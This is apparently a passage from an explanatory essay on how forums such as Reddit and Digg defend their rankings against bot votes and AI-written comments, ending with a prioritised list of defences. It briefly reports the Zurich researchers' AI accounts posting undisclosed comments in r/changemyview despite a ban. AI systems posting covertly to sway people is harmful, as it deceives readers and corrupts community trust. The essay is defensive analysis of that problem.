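These methods prove different things. Huffman called Face ID or Touch ID "the most lightweight way" to check for a human, as quoted in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026). Such a check shows that someone was present at the time, but not that this person has only one account or will choose what the account votes for the next day. Finding people to pass the checks would be a serious obstacle for an operator with 100,000 unattended bots, but it might take an operator with eight accounts only a few minutes. The Zurich researchers reviewed every comment before their software posted it, so someone was already available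 to pass a check.

Proof of personhood is a stricter check that tries to give each person a single credential, so that eight votes would require eight people. That would end the easiest injections, but a manipulator could still pay eight people or ask eight friends. A system that relies on a scanner would also exclude people who have no access to one or who object to it. On a forum about illness, abuse or politics in a repressive country, these may be the people with most reason to stay anonymous. They would have to trust the system not to reveal their names, even if it never does.

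What triggers a check matters as much as how the check works. It is unclear whether an account that only votes would trigger one, because press accounts describe the trigger mainly in terms of posting. Real users can also trigger it. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*, point out that people also post repetitively by hand, or partly by hand. If a tenth of the 198 real users whom the detector flagged in the earlier example refused the check or couldn't complete it, the forum would lose about 20 of them.

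In July 2026 Reddit also began requiring readers to log in to use its old page design, which it called "a significant source of abusive scraping and automated traffic". Cole K (2026), in *So Reddit has decided that plain HTML is unsafe*, objected that the new design was still open to people who weren't logged in. In October Huffman said that Reddit planned to require a login for all browsing, starting with tests in some countries outside the US, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). He gave commercial reasons as well, including more relevant advertising.

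Neither change does much to prevent planted votes, because voting on Reddit already required an account. The changes mainly burden people who read without one, many of whom arrive from a search engine. If some of these readers create accounts and begin to vote, their votes could slightly reduce the effect of a few planted ones.

### Labels and rules for AI comments

Reddit's "[App]" label marks accounts that use automation in permitted ways. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the label used to appear only on what apps posted, and from 31 March 2026 it also appeared on their profiles. Before that, Reddit relied largely on custom. Oda and colleagues mention an informal code, the "Bottiquette", under which developers should put "bot" in an account's name.

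Labels show readers which accounts are bots, and that seems to change how they respond, since award recipients in Oda and colleagues' experiment replied less to the open bot. But a covert operator won't apply for a label, and if most openly run bots have one, readers may even assume that unlabelled accounts are human. Readers also won't see a voter's label, because they can't see who cast each vote. A forum that wants labels to protect its ranking should stop labelled accounts from voting, or leave their votes out of the score.

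On Reddit, a person who pastes in text from a chatbot needs no label. Slashdot reports that the site allows AI-written posts and comments unless a community's moderators forbid them. But Hacker News's guidelines prohibit generated or AI-edited comments, and Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release, because many looked plausible but were wrong.

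Enforcing such a rule is difficult. In 2023 Stack Overflow's parent company told moderators to stop suspending people based on AI detectors, because it thought too many genuine contributors were being punished. Many moderators went on strike over this. Both sides had a point, because moderators were facing a flood of bad answers and the detectors did make mistakes. r/changemyview's ban on undisclosed AI comments did not stop the Zurich accounts. These cases suggest that a ban gives moderators grounds to remove a comment once they know it is AI-generated, and probably deters people who would rather follow the rules, but there is little reason to expect it to stop a planned injection.

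### Volunteer moderators

Moderators made over 52% of removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025, according to TechCentral.ie. This figure doesn't measure how well they catch manipulation, because it covers everything they remove, including off-topic posts and insults.

Moderators have the advantage of knowing their own forum. Someone who has read a gardening forum for years may notice that three new members have the same odd grievance about one brand of compost. In a small forum, moderators can also read each newcomer's first few comments before anyone else does. If 20 such comments arrive each day and each takes half a minute to read, the work takes ten minutes a day. A subreddit with thousands of newcomers a day would need full-time staff to do this.

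Coordinated votes are hard for moderators to detect. The moderators of r/netsec identified fewer than half of the Thinkst accounts, even with mass downvoting as a clue. They would see nothing unusual if eight accounts upvoted one decent post. Platforms could help by warning moderators when an unusual share of a post's votes comes from linked accounts, without revealing who voted.

Pre-approval has drawbacks too. A newcomer whose question waits six hours for a volunteer to approve it may not come back. Moderators can also misuse the power to decide who speaks, so a forum should keep a record of refusals and give people a way to appeal.

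### Digg's closure

Digg's attempt to return in 2026 is the clearest recent case of a forum losing control of its votes. Kevin Rose founded the original site in 2004, and it helped make voting on posts popular before Reddit overtook it. Ortutay (2025), in *Fresh off his bid to acquire TikTok, Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian*, reports that Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian announced in March 2025 that they would relaunch Digg with a focus on "humanity and connection". The open beta began on 14 January 2026. On 13 March the company announced layoffs, and the site closed.

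In Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that spammers found the site within hours because Google still gave weight to links from it. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors' tools, but "none of it was enough". Mezzell wrote that a community platform has lost its foundation once its votes, comments and engagement can't be trusted to be real.

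Digg had also underestimated how attached people were to their existing communities, according to the same statement, and Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that it failed to find a place in the market alongside established platforms. A company in that position has some incentive to emphasise an outside threat. A former user writing on the blog Set Side B agreed that AI bots had pushed content on the site, but disputed Digg's broader account of the internet and complained about Digg's own use of AI for moderation and summaries. The user also said that the site closed without warning and that everyone's posts, comments and votes vanished with it.

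Both explanations can be true. A new forum has few votes from real users, so each fake vote counts for more, and real users have less reason to stay if the front page is full of spam. As they leave, fake votes make up a larger share of the total. Digg hasn't published the figures that would show how much this happened, such as the number of real users each week or the share of votes it later judged to be fake.

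Rose returned to the company full-time in April. By May, Digg was back with an early test version of an AI news aggregator, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. This is a different product from the general forum that closed.

Digg faced a flood, so its closure is not evidence that a handful of votes can ruin a forum, but it is better evidence about when defences work. An account-age threshold is a poor defence for a newly opened site because most of its real users are new too. A new forum probably does better to admit people gradually, through invitations or small communities with active moderators, so it has some trusted voters before it becomes worth attacking. It can also tell search engines to ignore links in new posts, which removes one of the main rewards for spam.

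### Where to start

A small forum should spend its effort on newcomers and on the first hours of a post, in roughly this order:

1. Have moderators approve each new member's first few comments, if they can do so within an hour or two.
2. Let new members vote, but cap how many of their votes can affect a post while its position is settling. Require a longer record for downvotes.
3. Keep a log of who voted on what, and look through it every month for groups of accounts that repeatedly vote together.
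4. Require bots to carry a label, exclude them from voting, and publish a rule on AI-written comments.
5. Ask for a human check only when an account still looks suspicious after all this.

The first step comes before the log because a group of five may act only once, which leaves no pattern in the log. None of these steps requires members to reveal who they are. If moderators can't keep up with the first step, the cap on new members' votes becomes the priority.

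For a large forum, the most urgent step is to keep suspicious votes out of the ranking until it has checked them. It has the technical records to do this, and far too many newcomers to approve by hand. The second priority is checking that users are human. Suspicious voting as well as posting should trigger these checks, which should take place before the votes count and include an option for people without a suitable phone. Third, the forum should set rate limits on groups of linked accounts, which make it harder to reuse the same accounts on many posts. Fourth, it should warn its moderators about suspicious votes. Proof of personhood should come last, and only for decisions where a few false votes could do serious harm and members have another way to take part.
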